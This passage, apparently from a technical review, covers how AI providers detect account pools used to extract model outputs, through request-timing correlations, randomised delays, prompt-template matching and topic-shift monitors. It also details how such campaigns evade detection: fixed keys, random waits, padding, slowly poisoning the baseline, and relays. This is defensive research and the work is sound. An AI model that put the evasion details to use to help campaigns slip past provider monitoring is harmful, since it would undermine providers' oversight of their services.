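Khilar's study of dispatchers explains that the accounts in an extraction pool may take turns sending requests over a few seconds. Extraction software usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the complete answer and then sends the next. Khilar calls this a closed loop. If eight workers share 40 keys, at most eight requests can be in progress at once, and when one key goes quiet, its worker soon makes another key busy. Forty unrelated customers have no such connection, so the number of them waiting for an answer varies by chance.

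Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio, R:

R = variance of the pool's total requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances of its individual keys

If the keys are independent, their variances add and R is 1. If they take turns, their ups and downs cancel and R is below 1. If they are busy at the same moments, R is above 1.

For a simple pool, R follows from two numbers. Suppose that K workers are each busy a fraction p of the time, independently of one another, and send each request on a key picked at random from M keys. At any moment, each worker adds one request to the total with probability p, so the total has a variance of Kp(1 − p). Each worker is using any particular key with probability p/M, so that key has a variance of K(p/M)(1 − p/M), and all M keys together have Kp(1 − p/M). Dividing the first result by the last gives:

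R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

Suppose eight workers, each busy 80% of the time, share 40 keys. The total number of requests in progress has a variance of 1.28, and the variances of the individual keys add up to about 6.27, so R, the ratio of the two, is about 0.2. The total averages 6.4 and typically stays within about one of that average. If the keys varied just as much but independently, it would typically stay within 2.5.

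Adding workers doesn't hide the pattern, because K cancels out of the formula, but leaving workers idle most of the time does. If each worker is busy only 10% of the time, R is about 0.9, though the operator needs eight times as many workers to collect the same number of answers.

R also depends on the timescale. A pool can take turns from second to second and still start and stop together each day, which raises R. To remove slow changes like this, Khilar can divide the record into short blocks, such as 20 seconds, and subtract each block's average before calculating R.

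### What each dispatcher leaves behind

A common type of dispatcher, known as round-robin, uses a shared counter to go through the list of keys in order and start again at the end. Suppose a pool of 40 keys sends two requests a second and every answer takes three seconds. Each key gets a request every 20 seconds. The next key on the list starts half a second later, so the two are busy together for 2.5 seconds. The key five places along overlaps with the first for only half a second, and the key ten places along doesn't overlap with it. On a chart of the keys in list order, the busy ones would form a block of about six that moves round the list.

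These overlaps determine how strongly the activity of any two keys correlates. If each key is busy a fraction q of the time, and two keys are busy together a fraction s of the time, their correlation is (s − q²) / (q(1 − q)). In this example q is 3/20, or 0.15. For neighbouring keys s is 2.5/20, which gives a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is 0.41 for keys three places apart and −0.18 for keys ten places apart.

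Real answers vary in length, so Khilar averages the overlap over the lengths and delays measured in the pool. In a live test, the predicted correlations were typically off by 0.015 to 0.020, with no adjustment to fit the data. An investigator can infer the order of the list from the correlations. Khilar suggests that knowing the order could help predict which key a campaign will use after a ban.

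Timing can also show how many workers share a pool. A worker that waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for one second makes a request every four seconds. A pool that sends two requests a second must therefore have eight such workers. In general:

K = request rate × (average answer time + average pause)

The provider can estimate the pause from how soon new requests follow finished answers. Khilar's estimates were within 0.4 of the true number of workers for pools whose workers were always busy and added no random waits. For a client that sent every request on two keys and kept the faster answer, the estimate was about nine workers instead of six.

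The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many workers Alibaba needed on its busiest day. It made nearly 3 million exchanges that day, or about 35 a second. If each exchange took ten seconds including the pause (an invented figure), about 350 workers would have been enough. At a minute each, it would have needed about 2,100. Alibaba used over 3,500 accounts that day, so its workers probably either moved between accounts or spent much of their time idle. Only movement between accounts would leave the kind of link that Khilar looks for.

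The table shows the patterns that different dispatchers left in Khilar's live tests. The last column shows how well timing ranked the rest of each pool's keys when Khilar started from a fifth of them.

| How the client chooses a key | What the timing shows | AUC from a 20% seed |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys for each request, keeping the faster answer | Keys take turns | 0.98 |
| At random for each request | Keys take turns | 0.92–0.97 |
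| By a fixed calculation from the task's ID | Keys take turns | 0.94 |
| Each worker goes through the list separately | Each key has one usual successor | 0.90 |
| Same key until the provider refuses a request | Activity moves to another key just after a refusal | 0.79–0.81 |
| The key with the fewest requests in progress | Workers mostly return to the same key | 0.76 |
| One shared counter | A wave moves round the list | 0.72 |
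| Same key for up to a minute | Keys take turns slowly | 0.64–0.74 |
| Same key for a whole multi-step task | Keys take turns slowly | 0.5 |

### Finding the rest of a pool from a few accounts

The seed has to come from other evidence, such as a shared payment card or an alarm triggered by the content of the accounts' requests. Khilar's method then gives every other key three scores. The first is high if the key tends to be busy when the seed is quiet. The second is high if requests on the key often start within a second of an answer to a seed key finishing, or the other way round. The third is high if the key is busy at the same times as the seed. To choose between the scores, the method hides each seed key in turn and checks which score best finds it again, so it needs no examples of past campaigns.

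This is fast enough to be useful before a ban. In one live test, for a pool that chose keys at random, AUC reached 0.86 after 10 minutes of traffic and 0.94 after 20. When half of the seed keys were unrelated to the pool, AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15.

The round-robin pool was hard to expand, even though its wave was very distinctive. Each key correlates mainly with its neighbours on the list, so a few scattered seed keys are of little help in finding the keys between them.

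Even with a high AUC, many of the top-ranked accounts can be innocent. For each pool, Khilar took as many keys from the top of the ranking as the pool contained. When the pool chose keys at random, 72% of the keys taken belonged to it, but when the pool used the least busy key, only 29% did. A real provider wouldn't usually know the size of the pool, so it would also have to guess where to stop. The ranking is more useful for deciding which accounts to investigate next than which to ban.

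### Tests on a small server and on real traffic

Khilar's live tests used a very small language model on one graphics processor, with software simulating both the campaigns and the ordinary users. A detector with preset thresholds correctly identified the behaviour of all 12 groups of keys on a quiet server and 11 of 12 on an overloaded one. It also got 12 of 12 right in both halves of a test with two copies of the model and a limit of 15 requests a minute for each key. That test included five dispatchers that Khilar had not used to set the thresholds.

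The one mistake happened because the overloaded server slowed all responses at once, which made unrelated keys look busy at the same times. This effect can only raise R, so it doesn't make unrelated keys appear to alternate.

The best evidence comes from Khilar's test on three hours of Chutes traffic, taken from a year of request records released with *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. The records contain no known campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools to each hour. The detector recognised ten of the 11 every time and flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts. For pools that chose keys at random, by task or two at a time, the AUC from a 20% seed was 0.94 to 1.00.

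The detector also found real pools. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. If a dispatcher had picked accounts at random, the counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14, and the probability of counts this even would have been about 1 in 10^30. The detector identified the group as a relay that forwards requests in round-robin order.

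In another hour, 56 accounts each completed between 167 and 175 requests. The detector missed this group in the planned search of all accounts and found it only when Khilar later searched the busier accounts separately.

Khilar could not tell who runs either group. Both groups' behaviour matches a standard setting in open-source gateways, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on an open platform. In another group, 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments, with each account using a different model. Somebody was probably comparing the 16 models on the same questions.

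Searching all the accounts without a seed was much less successful. It didn't find the simulated round-robin pool in any of the three hours. Unrelated accounts sometimes correlate by chance, and with more accounts these coincidences form a stronger background. A longer record weakens it. Khilar's estimate of the time needed is:

T = κ²Nτ / θ²

N is the number of accounts, τ is how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself, and θ is the strength of the pool's wave. κ corrects for how uneven real traffic is. Khilar set it at 3.2 after one simulated pool took longer to find than expected. For the 46-account relay, τ was 5.3 seconds and θ was 6.8, so the predicted time to find it among 3,014 accounts was 59 minutes. The detector took 60 minutes, but it took about twice the predicted time to find the 56-account relay among the busier accounts. By the same formula, finding the 46-account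 relay would take about 33 hours among 100,000 accounts and nearly two weeks among a million. A campaign whose accounts last only a few hours would end long before then.

A provider would also have to adjust its thresholds regularly, based on its own recent traffic. In one of the three hours, groups of busy accounts crossed Khilar's fixed threshold four times as often as the target allowed, partly because some of the groups contained members of the 56-account relay. *A Year in LLM Serving* found that demand on Chutes changed over the year and that usage differed widely between users and models.

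### Honest companies share machinery too

The honest company that Khilar's detector flagged as if it were a campaign had ten keys and chose one at random for each request. In one test, the company's R was 0.097, and a campaign with the same dispatcher had an R of 0.096. From a 20% seed, the company's other keys were found with an AUC of 1.00, which made them even easier to find than the campaign's.

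Software that switches between accounts is easy to get. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API. Of the 1,588 routes it traced from these projects to a model, 304 (19%) selected or rotated accounts. Many of the projects break providers' terms, but someone who uses one for free coding help is not running an extraction campaign. The study also found shared code in 90 of the projects, so two account pools with the same kind of dispatcher may belong to unrelated operators who downloaded the same software.

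Honest pools limit how well a search without a seed can work. If a platform has ten honest pools for every campaign, a detector that flags every pool and campaign and makes no other mistakes will still be wrong about ten of every eleven groups it flags. Each of the three Chutes hours contained one rotating group among a few thousand accounts, and it is unclear whether any of these groups was a campaign.

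A provider can ignore keys from the same billing organisation, because it already knows they are linked. This doesn't help with resellers, or with teams whose members opened separate accounts. Khilar recommends using timing to extend an existing extraction alarm to more accounts, rather than to ban accounts automatically. If the original alarm was wrong, timing may still lead investigators to the rest of an honest company's accounts.

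### Traffic that leaves no link

If each worker always uses the same key, nothing connects one key's activity with another's, and R is 1. The provider sees the same steady accounts it would see if unrelated customers were each running one long job. A relay that forwards requests at random moments on random keys also leaves no link, because it doesn't wait for one answer before it sends the next request. Khilar proves that if a timing test wrongly flags at most 1% of honest groups that behave like this, it can catch at most 1% of such campaigns, no matter how much data or which statistic it uses.

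Hiding in this way sometimes barely slows an operator down. Khilar simulated campaigns against the Chutes traffic and compared their speed with a round-robin pool's. When each key had a generous limit, fixing each worker to one key caused almost no slowdown. When the limits were tight and the operator could run only eight workers, the best evasion ran at 55–61% of the round-robin speed. With 40 workers, it ran at 83–87%. An operator with a very large pool and plenty of workers can probably tolerate the slowdown.

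Tying workers to fixed keys can also hurt the operator by concentrating requests on fewer accounts, which gives a per-account monitor more requests to examine on each one.

Random waits between requests were much less effective at hiding a round-robin pool. The detector still recognised the wave with waits of up to 30 seconds, which roughly halved the speed of an eight-worker pool. But waits of up to two seconds reduced the AUC of seed expansion from above 0.9 to 0.69. This is a serious weakness, because expansion is the most practical use of timing. Khilar's results are therefore most relevant to operators who use ordinary tools and do not disguise their timing.

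### Delaying answers at random

A provider can also run an experiment to test whether two keys are linked. In Khilar's version, the provider secretly flips a coin for each request and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If a worker is waiting for that answer before it sends its next request on another key, that request will be late too. The delay won't affect requests on unrelated keys.

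The provider then compares how soon requests start on the other keys after heads and after tails. It uses a randomisation test to check whether a difference could be luck. Suppose it delayed five of ten answers, which could be chosen in 252 ways. Without a link, the probability that the actual choice produces a bigger difference than any of the other 251 is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The calculation is exact whatever ordinary traffic looks like, because the provider made the random choices itself. With thousands of answers, it checks only a random sample of the possible choices.

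Other requests dilute the effect. If half the requests that start on the suspected keys in the second after an answer come from the same worker, a delay of 150 milliseconds moves the average by only 75 milliseconds. By Khilar's formula, that shift would still be nearly six standard deviations from chance after 1,000 answers, with one other request a second.

Khilar divided several pools in half and tested whether delaying requests from one half affected the other. The test linked the halves of every pool that changed keys on each request and added no random waits, with a 1-in-2,000 probability that the result was luck. In each of two live runs, none of 50 groups of simulated ordinary users reached the 1-in-100 level. But the test also linked the honest company's keys, because its workers also waited for one answer before sending the next request.

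A client could easily notice a 150-millisecond delay at the end of an answer, because the pieces of an answer normally arrived about 25 milliseconds apart. It could then subtract the delay and remove the link. When Khilar spread the delay over the whole answer, a client could barely do better than chance at telling which answers were delayed (an AUC of 0.55). Random waits were harder for the test to overcome. With waits of up to two seconds, it found no link after 36 minutes.

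The delays slow honest users slightly. Delaying half of all answers by 150 milliseconds added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer. On the overloaded server, this raised the typical answer time from 5.69 to 5.76 seconds. A person reading the answer won't notice if the provider delays only the end, because the earlier text is already on the screen. Software that waits for the full answer will lose the time, so a coding agent that makes 500 requests one after another would take about 38 seconds longer. Khilar recommends delaying answers only for keys already under suspicion, and choosing those keys before flipping the coins so that the test remains exact.

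### Watching what follows a refusal

Providers already refuse requests when a key exceeds its limit, which gives them a similar test without adding delays. If a client responds to a refusal by switching to another key, a request should arrive on the second key almost immediately.

In Khilar's live test, when pools switched keys after a refusal, their other keys started requests within 0.3 seconds far more often than usual, by 20 to 55 standard deviations. Workers fixed to one key retried on that same key, and the other keys became slightly less active than expected.

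The evidence is much weaker for a single pair of accounts. Workers that use a key until the provider refuses their requests can all move to the next key within a second. If an unrelated person's answer finishes just before that burst, the person's account appears to have handed work to several workers at once. One version of Khilar's search for such hand-offs linked ordinary users to campaign keys in 47 of 800 cases, and a corrected version still did so in six. Khilar recommends confirming these links with random delays or a separate period of traffic before anyone acts on them.

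This test can also flag honest customers, because many companies want their software to try another key when one reaches its limit. Honest customers face no extra refusals as long as the provider enforces only its usual limits.

### Throttling a group at random

A provider can also throttle a suspected group, limiting how much work its accounts can do. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, Khilar simulated a 12-week test of this kind. Each week, the provider decides at random whether to throttle the group. It also watches 50 other accounts whose questions have shifted in the same way as the group's. If those accounts do more work in the throttled weeks, or one week later, the group's work has probably moved to them.

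Because the schedule is random, the provider can again run an exact test, comparing the result under the actual schedule with the results under the alternatives. Twelve weeks allow 4,096 schedules, or 4,094 without the two in which every week is the same. In 120 simulated runs without a campaign, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level, about as many as chance would produce.

The test detected every simulated campaign that moved its throttled work to other accounts, as long as some of the campaign's accounts were still outside the suspected group. A campaign that dropped the work instead lost 40% of its output. But the test also raised an alarm in 82–98% of runs with an honest team of 20 accounts that shared a queue and had a backup arrangement, because the team's work had moved, as the arrangement intended.

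This experiment harms honest users much more than a short delay would. In the larger simulated populations, 27–46% of the accounts in the suspected group belonged to honest users. The provider would throttle about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected, each for around six of the 12 weeks.

The schedule is also too slow for many real campaigns. If Alibaba's accounts lasted about six days on average, a rough estimate from its account totals, most would have disappeared before the second week of the test. A provider could throttle accounts for random hours instead of weeks, but Khilar didn't test this, and honest customers in the group would still get reduced service about half the time.

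## Shared prompt templates and questions that shift together

An operator can disguise where requests come from and when they arrive, but still has to send prompts that use the abilities being copied. A provider can therefore look for accounts that repeat the same instructions or switch to the same unusual subject at about the same time. This comparison requires stored prompts, so the provider can't do it for customers who have zero data retention.

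### Fixed prompts and their variations

Software that collects answers in bulk often uses a template, a fixed text in which only the question changes. Anthropic saw one such template, a data-analyst prompt, in many variations across hundreds of accounts.

Alibaba's software added one fixed prompt to every request, which was even easier to match. Anthropic says the prompt forced Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before the final answer. The tags probably let the software separate the reasoning from the answer automatically, so Alibaba had a good reason to keep the wording constant. Khilar writes that Anthropic linked the accounts through this prompt. Anthropic's report doesn't say so, but it would have been easy, because a provider can hash the fixed text and look up every account that sent it.

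Operators also experiment before they settle on a template. Anthropic describes an unnamed developer that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. If the developer reused the wording, it could link the accounts in the attack to those in the test, even if the developer had replaced every account.

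### Matching text that has changed slightly

Exact matching fails as soon as somebody changes a word. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, describes a standard way to find texts that are nearly the same. The method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of letters or words, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts, J, is the number of shingles that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

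The ten-word prompt "You are an expert data analyst. Show your complete reasoning." contains eight three-word sequences. Changing "data" to "financial" alters three of them and leaves five. The two prompts contain 11 different sequences between them, so J is 5/11, or 0.45. One changed word lowers J much less in a longer template. In the middle of a 100-word prompt, it leaves 95 of the 98 sequences intact, and J is 0.94.

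A long question can hide a template. If two requests each contain the same 100-word template and a different 100-word question, J is only about 0.33. The provider can reduce this problem by comparing system prompts separately. (A system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, apart from what the user types.)

Comparing every pair of prompts would take far too long. Alibaba's nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day form about 4.5 trillion pairs, which would take about 52 days to check at a million comparisons a second.

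MinHash is a shortcut that replaces each prompt with a short list of numbers. It puts all possible sequences in a random order and records which of a prompt's sequences comes first. Two prompts have the same record exactly when the first of all the sequences found in either prompt is found in both. Each of those sequences is equally likely to come first, so the chance of a match is exactly J. With 100 different orders, each prompt gets a signature of 100 numbers, and the proportion that match between two prompts estimates J. In practice, hash functions replace the random orders.

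The provider still has to avoid comparing every pair of signatures. It can divide each signature into b bands of r numbers and fully compare two prompts only if they match throughout at least one band. One band matches with probability J^r, so the chance that a pair gets a full comparison is:

P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

Leskovec uses 20 bands of five numbers. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328. The chance that no band matches is 0.672^20, or about 0.00035, so the search finds 99.965% of such pairs. At a similarity of 0.3, each band matches with probability 0.00243, so only 4.74% of pairs get a full comparison, which then rejects them.

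Most unrelated prompts have even less in common. If their similarity were typically 0.05 (an invented figure), about six pairs in a million would share a band. That would leave the provider about 28 million of the 4.5 trillion pairs to check, which would take half a minute.

Stricter settings require fewer full comparisons but miss more similar pairs. With ten bands of ten numbers, almost no pairs with a similarity of 0.3 would get a full comparison, but the search would miss about a third of pairs at 0.8. The original settings would find only about 7% of pairs at 0.33, the similarity of the two requests with long questions. But if 300 accounts each sent one such request, each request would match about 22 others on average. A provider that accepted matches with similarity this low could connect much of the campaign, but it would also link more unrelated accounts.

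### Text that strangers share

Matching prompts don't always come from the same operator. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode add their own instructions, which can be very long, to a user's request. If a tool added 5,000 words and two strangers each wrote 50, their requests would have a similarity of 0.98, higher than that of two campaign prompts that differ by one word. People also copy prompts from tutorials, public collections and course handouts.

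A provider can reduce these false links by ignoring sequences that appear in too many accounts. But a large campaign's template can be common enough to look like text from popular software. A provider that ignored any text sent by more than 3,000 accounts could miss Alibaba's fixed prompt, since that campaign used over 3,500 accounts on its busiest day. It would be safer to keep a list of text from known tools and investigate any other text that suddenly becomes common.

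*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) gives some idea of how much discounting can help. It compares wallets, which are accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, by their patterns of transactions. Some belonged to ordinary users, and others, called Sybil wallets, belonged to people who each used many wallets to collect free tokens. The Sybil wallets resembled each other more than ordinary wallets did, by 0.122 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed transactions with certain very popular or revealing programs, about a quarter of the total, the gap grew to 0.233. However, they used the wallets' known labels to decide what to remove, and a provider searching for an unknown campaign has no such labels.

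### Comparing what accounts ask about

An operator can defeat template matching by rewording every prompt or by asking questions that share no wording, but the accounts may still share an unusual subject. Khilar's study of query monitoring assumes that the provider has failed to link a campaign's accounts by payment, network or device, and can use only their questions. Each week, the monitor looks for a group of accounts whose questions, taken together, are unusual compared with past weeks.

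The monitor first gives each account a fingerprint of its topics. A small language model converts every question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions on similar subjects get similar numbers. The monitor then applies about 300 random probes. Each probe turns every question into an arrow and adds up the arrows for the whole account. Arrows for questions on one subject point roughly the same way and add up to a long arrow, while arrows for questions on scattered subjects mostly cancel out.

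The monitor then compares each fingerprint with the previous four weeks of traffic. For an account that asked n questions, it subtracts n times the average question's fingerprint and divides the result by √n, which puts heavy and light users on the same scale. It also adjusts for how much each part of the fingerprint normally varies. An account that asks about popular subjects in the usual proportions no longer stands out.

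The monitor then builds a matrix with one row and one column for each account. An entry is large if its two accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction. The matrix's leading eigenvector gives each account a weight that reflects how much it contributes to the strongest pattern in the matrix. The monitor selects the fewest accounts that together carry half of the weight.

Finally, the monitor scores the selected group. The score, which Khilar calls two-scale, is high if the group's questions concentrate on a broad subject but contain few near-duplicates. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set above almost all scores from past weeks. Those scores have to come from real traffic, because shuffling questions among accounts to simulate it would break up groups of ordinary users who ask similar questions and make the threshold too low. The threshold also has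 to be updated as traffic changes. When Khilar set thresholds only once, using early weeks, they caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

### Why the monitor removes each account's own term

The diagonal of the matrix compares each account with itself, so one person with a narrow interest can dominate the matrix. Suppose a student asks only about chemistry and differs from normal traffic by 10 units, while fifty campaign accounts each differ by one unit, all in the direction of mathematics. A pattern's strength depends on the squares of these distances, so the student scores 100, the campaign scores 50 × 1 = 50, and the monitor would select the student.

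Khilar's solution is to scale every account to the same length and delete the diagonal, which the study calls hollowing. The student has nothing in common with anyone else and now scores 0. The campaign scores 49, because each account matches 49 others. In symbols, the new matrix is:

R = Δ^(−1/2) (YYᵀ − Δ) Δ^(−1/2)

Each row of Y is one account's adjusted fingerprint, after subtracting the week's average, and Δ contains the diagonal terms.

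Hollowing also helps against padding, which means mixing ordinary questions into each campaign account. Padding makes an account differ less from normal traffic but doesn't change the direction in which it differs. If padding halved each campaign account's distance from normal traffic in the example, the campaign's score would drop from 50 to 12.5 in the original matrix but stay at 49 in the hollowed one. Real accounts never line up this perfectly, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

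### Results on 17 weeks of chat traffic

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from 56 weeks, then froze every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks. In the tests with a campaign, Khilar replaced ordinary accounts with 50 simulated ones, each about as busy as a typical user.

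The table shows how often two versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The simpler version uses the original matrix, and the other uses the hollowed matrix.

| What Khilar added to the traffic | Simpler two-scale test | Hollowed version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| A campaign asking mathematics questions | 86% | 100% |
| The same campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% |
| A campaign using real users' questions, half of them mathematical | 0% | 4% |
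| An honest customer testing the model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| An honest customer testing the model from three accounts | 88% | 34% |

These results come from groups of 64 to 252 accounts. Khilar repeated the tests with a second embedding model and with larger groups of 260 to 469 accounts, which included every account that asked at least five questions that week. Across all these runs, the monitor caught the plain campaign in 86–100% of weeks, and the hollowed version caught the padded campaign in 50–96% of weeks.

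An alarm exposes only part of the campaign. Nearly all the accounts that the simpler test flagged were members, but they were only about 6 to 16 of the 50. An operator could even choose which ones it flagged. When Khilar gave the most distinctive questions to five campaign accounts, the simpler test flagged those five and none of the other 45. Banning them would have done the operator little harm. Even then, the hollowed version flagged about half of the other 45.

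Hiding a campaign reduced how much a model learned from it, at least in one case. A tiny model that lacked the skill lost 24–48% of its improvement when half of the questions were padding, and every campaign that evaded all of Khilar's detectors kept at most 42% of the improvement. A model that already had the skill had no measurable loss. The best hidden campaign used mathematics problems that a small language model had reworded to sound like real users, and only 7.9% of the rewordings passed as genuine. Today's best models would surely write more convincing ones, so hiding probably sacrifices less of the improvement now than it did in this experiment.

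Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, also found that natural questions are hard to detect. They tested batches of 50 questions instead of groups of accounts. One simulated attack started with three questions and generated 997 more from templates and follow-ups, and two detectors flagged all 20 of its batches. Another attack drew on a fixed pool of questions, 80% of which were real users' requests. Of the 20 batches from that attack, one of the two detectors flagged none and the other flagged one. PRADA, the per-account monitor from 2018, flagged no batches from the first attack and one from the second. It also flagged one of the four batches of ordinary questions, but four batches are too few to measure false alarms properly.

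### The limit set by ordinary users

Khilar shows that benign coordination, such as shared homework, limits every monitor that relies on questions alone, however much data it has.

Suppose that in a proportion π of ordinary weeks, an innocent group asks exactly what a campaign would ask. The monitor can't distinguish such a week from one with a campaign, so it must raise an alarm equally often in both. If it catches campaigns with probability p, the innocent group causes false alarms in at least a proportion pπ of ordinary weeks. The provider allows false alarms in no more than a proportion α of weeks, which means:

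p ≤ α / π

If a homework group whose prompts match a campaign's appears in one week out of ten, and the provider allows false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 10% of campaigns. If such a group appears in half of all weeks, the limit is 2%. To catch 80% of campaigns when the group appears in one week out of ten, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 8% of weeks. The limit disappears only if such groups are rarer than the false alarms the provider allows, or if the provider can distinguish the students from the campaign in another way, such as by how they pay.

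A campaign has to stand out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. A large platform has many innocent groups, though they seldom match a campaign perfectly. Khilar recommends that providers measure how coordinated their ordinary users are by comparing the strongest pattern in the hollowed matrix with the strongest pattern after shuffling questions among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the weeks Khilar used for the design and 2.22 in the later weeks. The hollowed version still caught padded campaigns slightly more often in the later weeks, so this ratio alone does not predict how well a monitor will work.

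### Where the monitor fails

The most obvious problem is that honest customers who evaluate the model also set off the alarm, as the table's last two rows show. The simpler test even caught campaigns more often when people had written the questions (94%) than when software had generated them (79%). It detects a shift in subject, whatever the reason. Evaluations that covered many subjects caused an alarm in only 2–7% of weeks, so customers with a narrow purpose are most at risk.

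A patient operator can also corrupt the baseline. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily during the eight weeks before the test, and the monitor learned to treat it as normal. The hollowed version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the simpler test's fell from 80% to 2%. A long history doesn't prevent this. If the provider has 1,000 past scores and allows 1% false alarms, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score, and a dozen high scores from contaminated weeks are enough to raise it.

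Keeping an old baseline that the campaign hasn't touched helps only partly. In an earlier run with the simpler test, slow growth cut detection from 95% to 12%, and an old baseline raised it to 44%. The old baseline also raised false alarms to 5.2%, because ordinary traffic had changed in the meantime.

For a large provider, the most serious limit is that campaign accounts may be too small a share of the total to detect. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms rare. With 50 campaign accounts among 10,000, the simpler test caught nothing. The true campaign accounts did score above the threshold at every population size when Khilar scored them directly, but the monitor had selected the wrong accounts because some innocent groups formed stronger patterns.

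Checking up to 20 patterns instead of one largely solved this for plain campaigns, with detection rates of 93–100%. But Khilar set the detection thresholds using the test data, which a provider can't do. The best version with realistic thresholds had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A provider could try to raise the campaign's share of the accounts it searches by first narrowing the search to accounts that share a trait. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would be 0.35% of a million accounts, but 17.5% of 20,000 accounts that had the same brand of virtual card (both totals are invented). The trait has to be one that the campaign's accounts have in common. Dividing a platform into small groups at random scatters those accounts, and every detector failed when Khilar put one campaign account in each group.

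### Relayed questions

Relays are probably the hardest case, because real people write the questions they forward. If a relay's accounts behave statistically as its customers would on their own, no monitor that uses only the questions can detect those accounts. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Relays may leave traces. In one of Khilar's tests, each simulated account sent random questions from many real users. The hollowed version ranked weeks containing these accounts above ordinary weeks with an AUC of 0.88, probably because one real person sticks to fewer subjects. A relay that scatters its customers' requests at random would create similar accounts. But the evidence was too weak to act on, and the monitor caught none of these simulated campaigns at its normal threshold.

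DeepSeek's relay might be easier to notice than one that forwards everything, because it selected users of certain coding tools, whose requests would mostly be about programming. But a very large number of honest customers also send mostly programming requests.

Template matching may work better when a relay changes accounts in the middle of a conversation. Coding software resends earlier messages with each request, so both accounts would send long passages of the same private text. If one account sends a 10,000-word conversation and another sends the same conversation with 500 more words, the similarity is about 0.95. This text should be very rare, unlike a coding tool's instructions. The match could still come from one programmer with two accounts or from colleagues working on the same files. A relay can avoid this link by keeping each conversation on one account.

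### Starting from known accounts

The hollowed matrix is much more useful when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts, perhaps from a shared payment card. Khilar started with 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and added the 50 accounts whose questions shifted most like theirs. The resulting group included 96–100% of the campaign, even among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where a search without known accounts usually failed. Starting from known accounts directs the search to the campaign's pattern instead of stronger patterns among innocent accounts.

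This result is optimistic because Khilar knew the campaign's size and used it to decide how many accounts to add. If the 50 additions didn't include the seed, the final list had 65 accounts, and at least 15 of them were innocent. A provider that overestimated the campaign's size would include more innocent accounts. Khilar's timing method can also expand a seed, even to members that were not identified by their questions.

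A seed becomes less useful as a campaign changes. An operator that switches to a newly released model, as MiniMax did, may change its questions too. The Ethereum study measured a similar effect. Bartnicki and Chudziak recorded the rhythm, structure and purpose of each wallet's transactions as a string of symbols. They compared two wallets by measuring how much a standard compression program shrank their strings when it processed them together. Wallets that run the same script repeat the same patterns, so their strings compress well together.

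They then split each wallet's history in half and looked for the ten wallets most similar to each Sybil wallet. When they compared later halves with each other, 93.3% of Sybil wallets had at least one other Sybil wallet among their ten. This fell to 78.2% when they compared later halves with other wallets' earlier halves. A third of the wallets in the test were Sybils, so ten wallets picked at random would include at least one Sybil about 98% of the time. The Sybil wallets without a match had therefore come to resemble other kinds of user.

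Most of the similarity remained, however. The proportion of Sybils among the ten nearest wallets fell only from 70.7% to 69.3%. But the test counted any Sybil wallet as a match, whoever controlled it, so links to a particular operator could weaken faster. The researchers also split each history at its own midpoint instead of on a fixed date, so the results don't show how many weeks a seed stays useful to a provider.

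## Combining weak links into clusters of accounts

A shared card brand, a shared network or a similar run of questions is weak evidence by itself, but several together can be convincing if the provider has a sound way of combining them. Statisticians developed one for record linkage, which means recognising the same person in two files, such as hospital records and a death register, when the files share no ID number and the names and dates contain mistakes. Much record linkage still follows a method that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969.

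### Match weights

For each signal, the method needs to know m, how often the signal matches when two accounts have the same operator, and u, how often it matches when they have different operators. A match multiplies the odds of a shared operator by m/u. Adding is easier than multiplying, so each match gets a weight of log(m/u). With base-10 logarithms, a weight of 2 makes the odds 100 times higher.

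A mismatch has a weight of log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually a small negative number. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) gives missing values a weight of zero. This would suit customers with zero data retention, whose prompts the provider can't compare.

The provider adds these weights to the starting odds. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, one campaign runs 1,000 of them, and everybody else has a single account. The accounts form about 5 billion pairs, and in about 500,000 of those both accounts belong to the campaign. Before the provider looks at any signal, the odds that a random pair shares an operator are therefore about 1 to 10,000, or −4 on the logarithmic scale. The table gives invented values for three signals.

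| Signal | m | u | Weight of a match | Weight of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment card | 0.2 | 0.00001 | +4.3 | −0.1 |
| Same hosting network | 0.5 | 0.01 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| Same prompt template | 0.8 | 0.001 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

If the network, template and card all match, the total is 4.9, which means the odds are about 80,000 to 1 that the accounts share an operator. If the network and template match but the cards differ, the total is 0.5, and the odds are about 3 to 1. If only the card matches, the total is −0.7, and the chance of a shared operator is about one in six.

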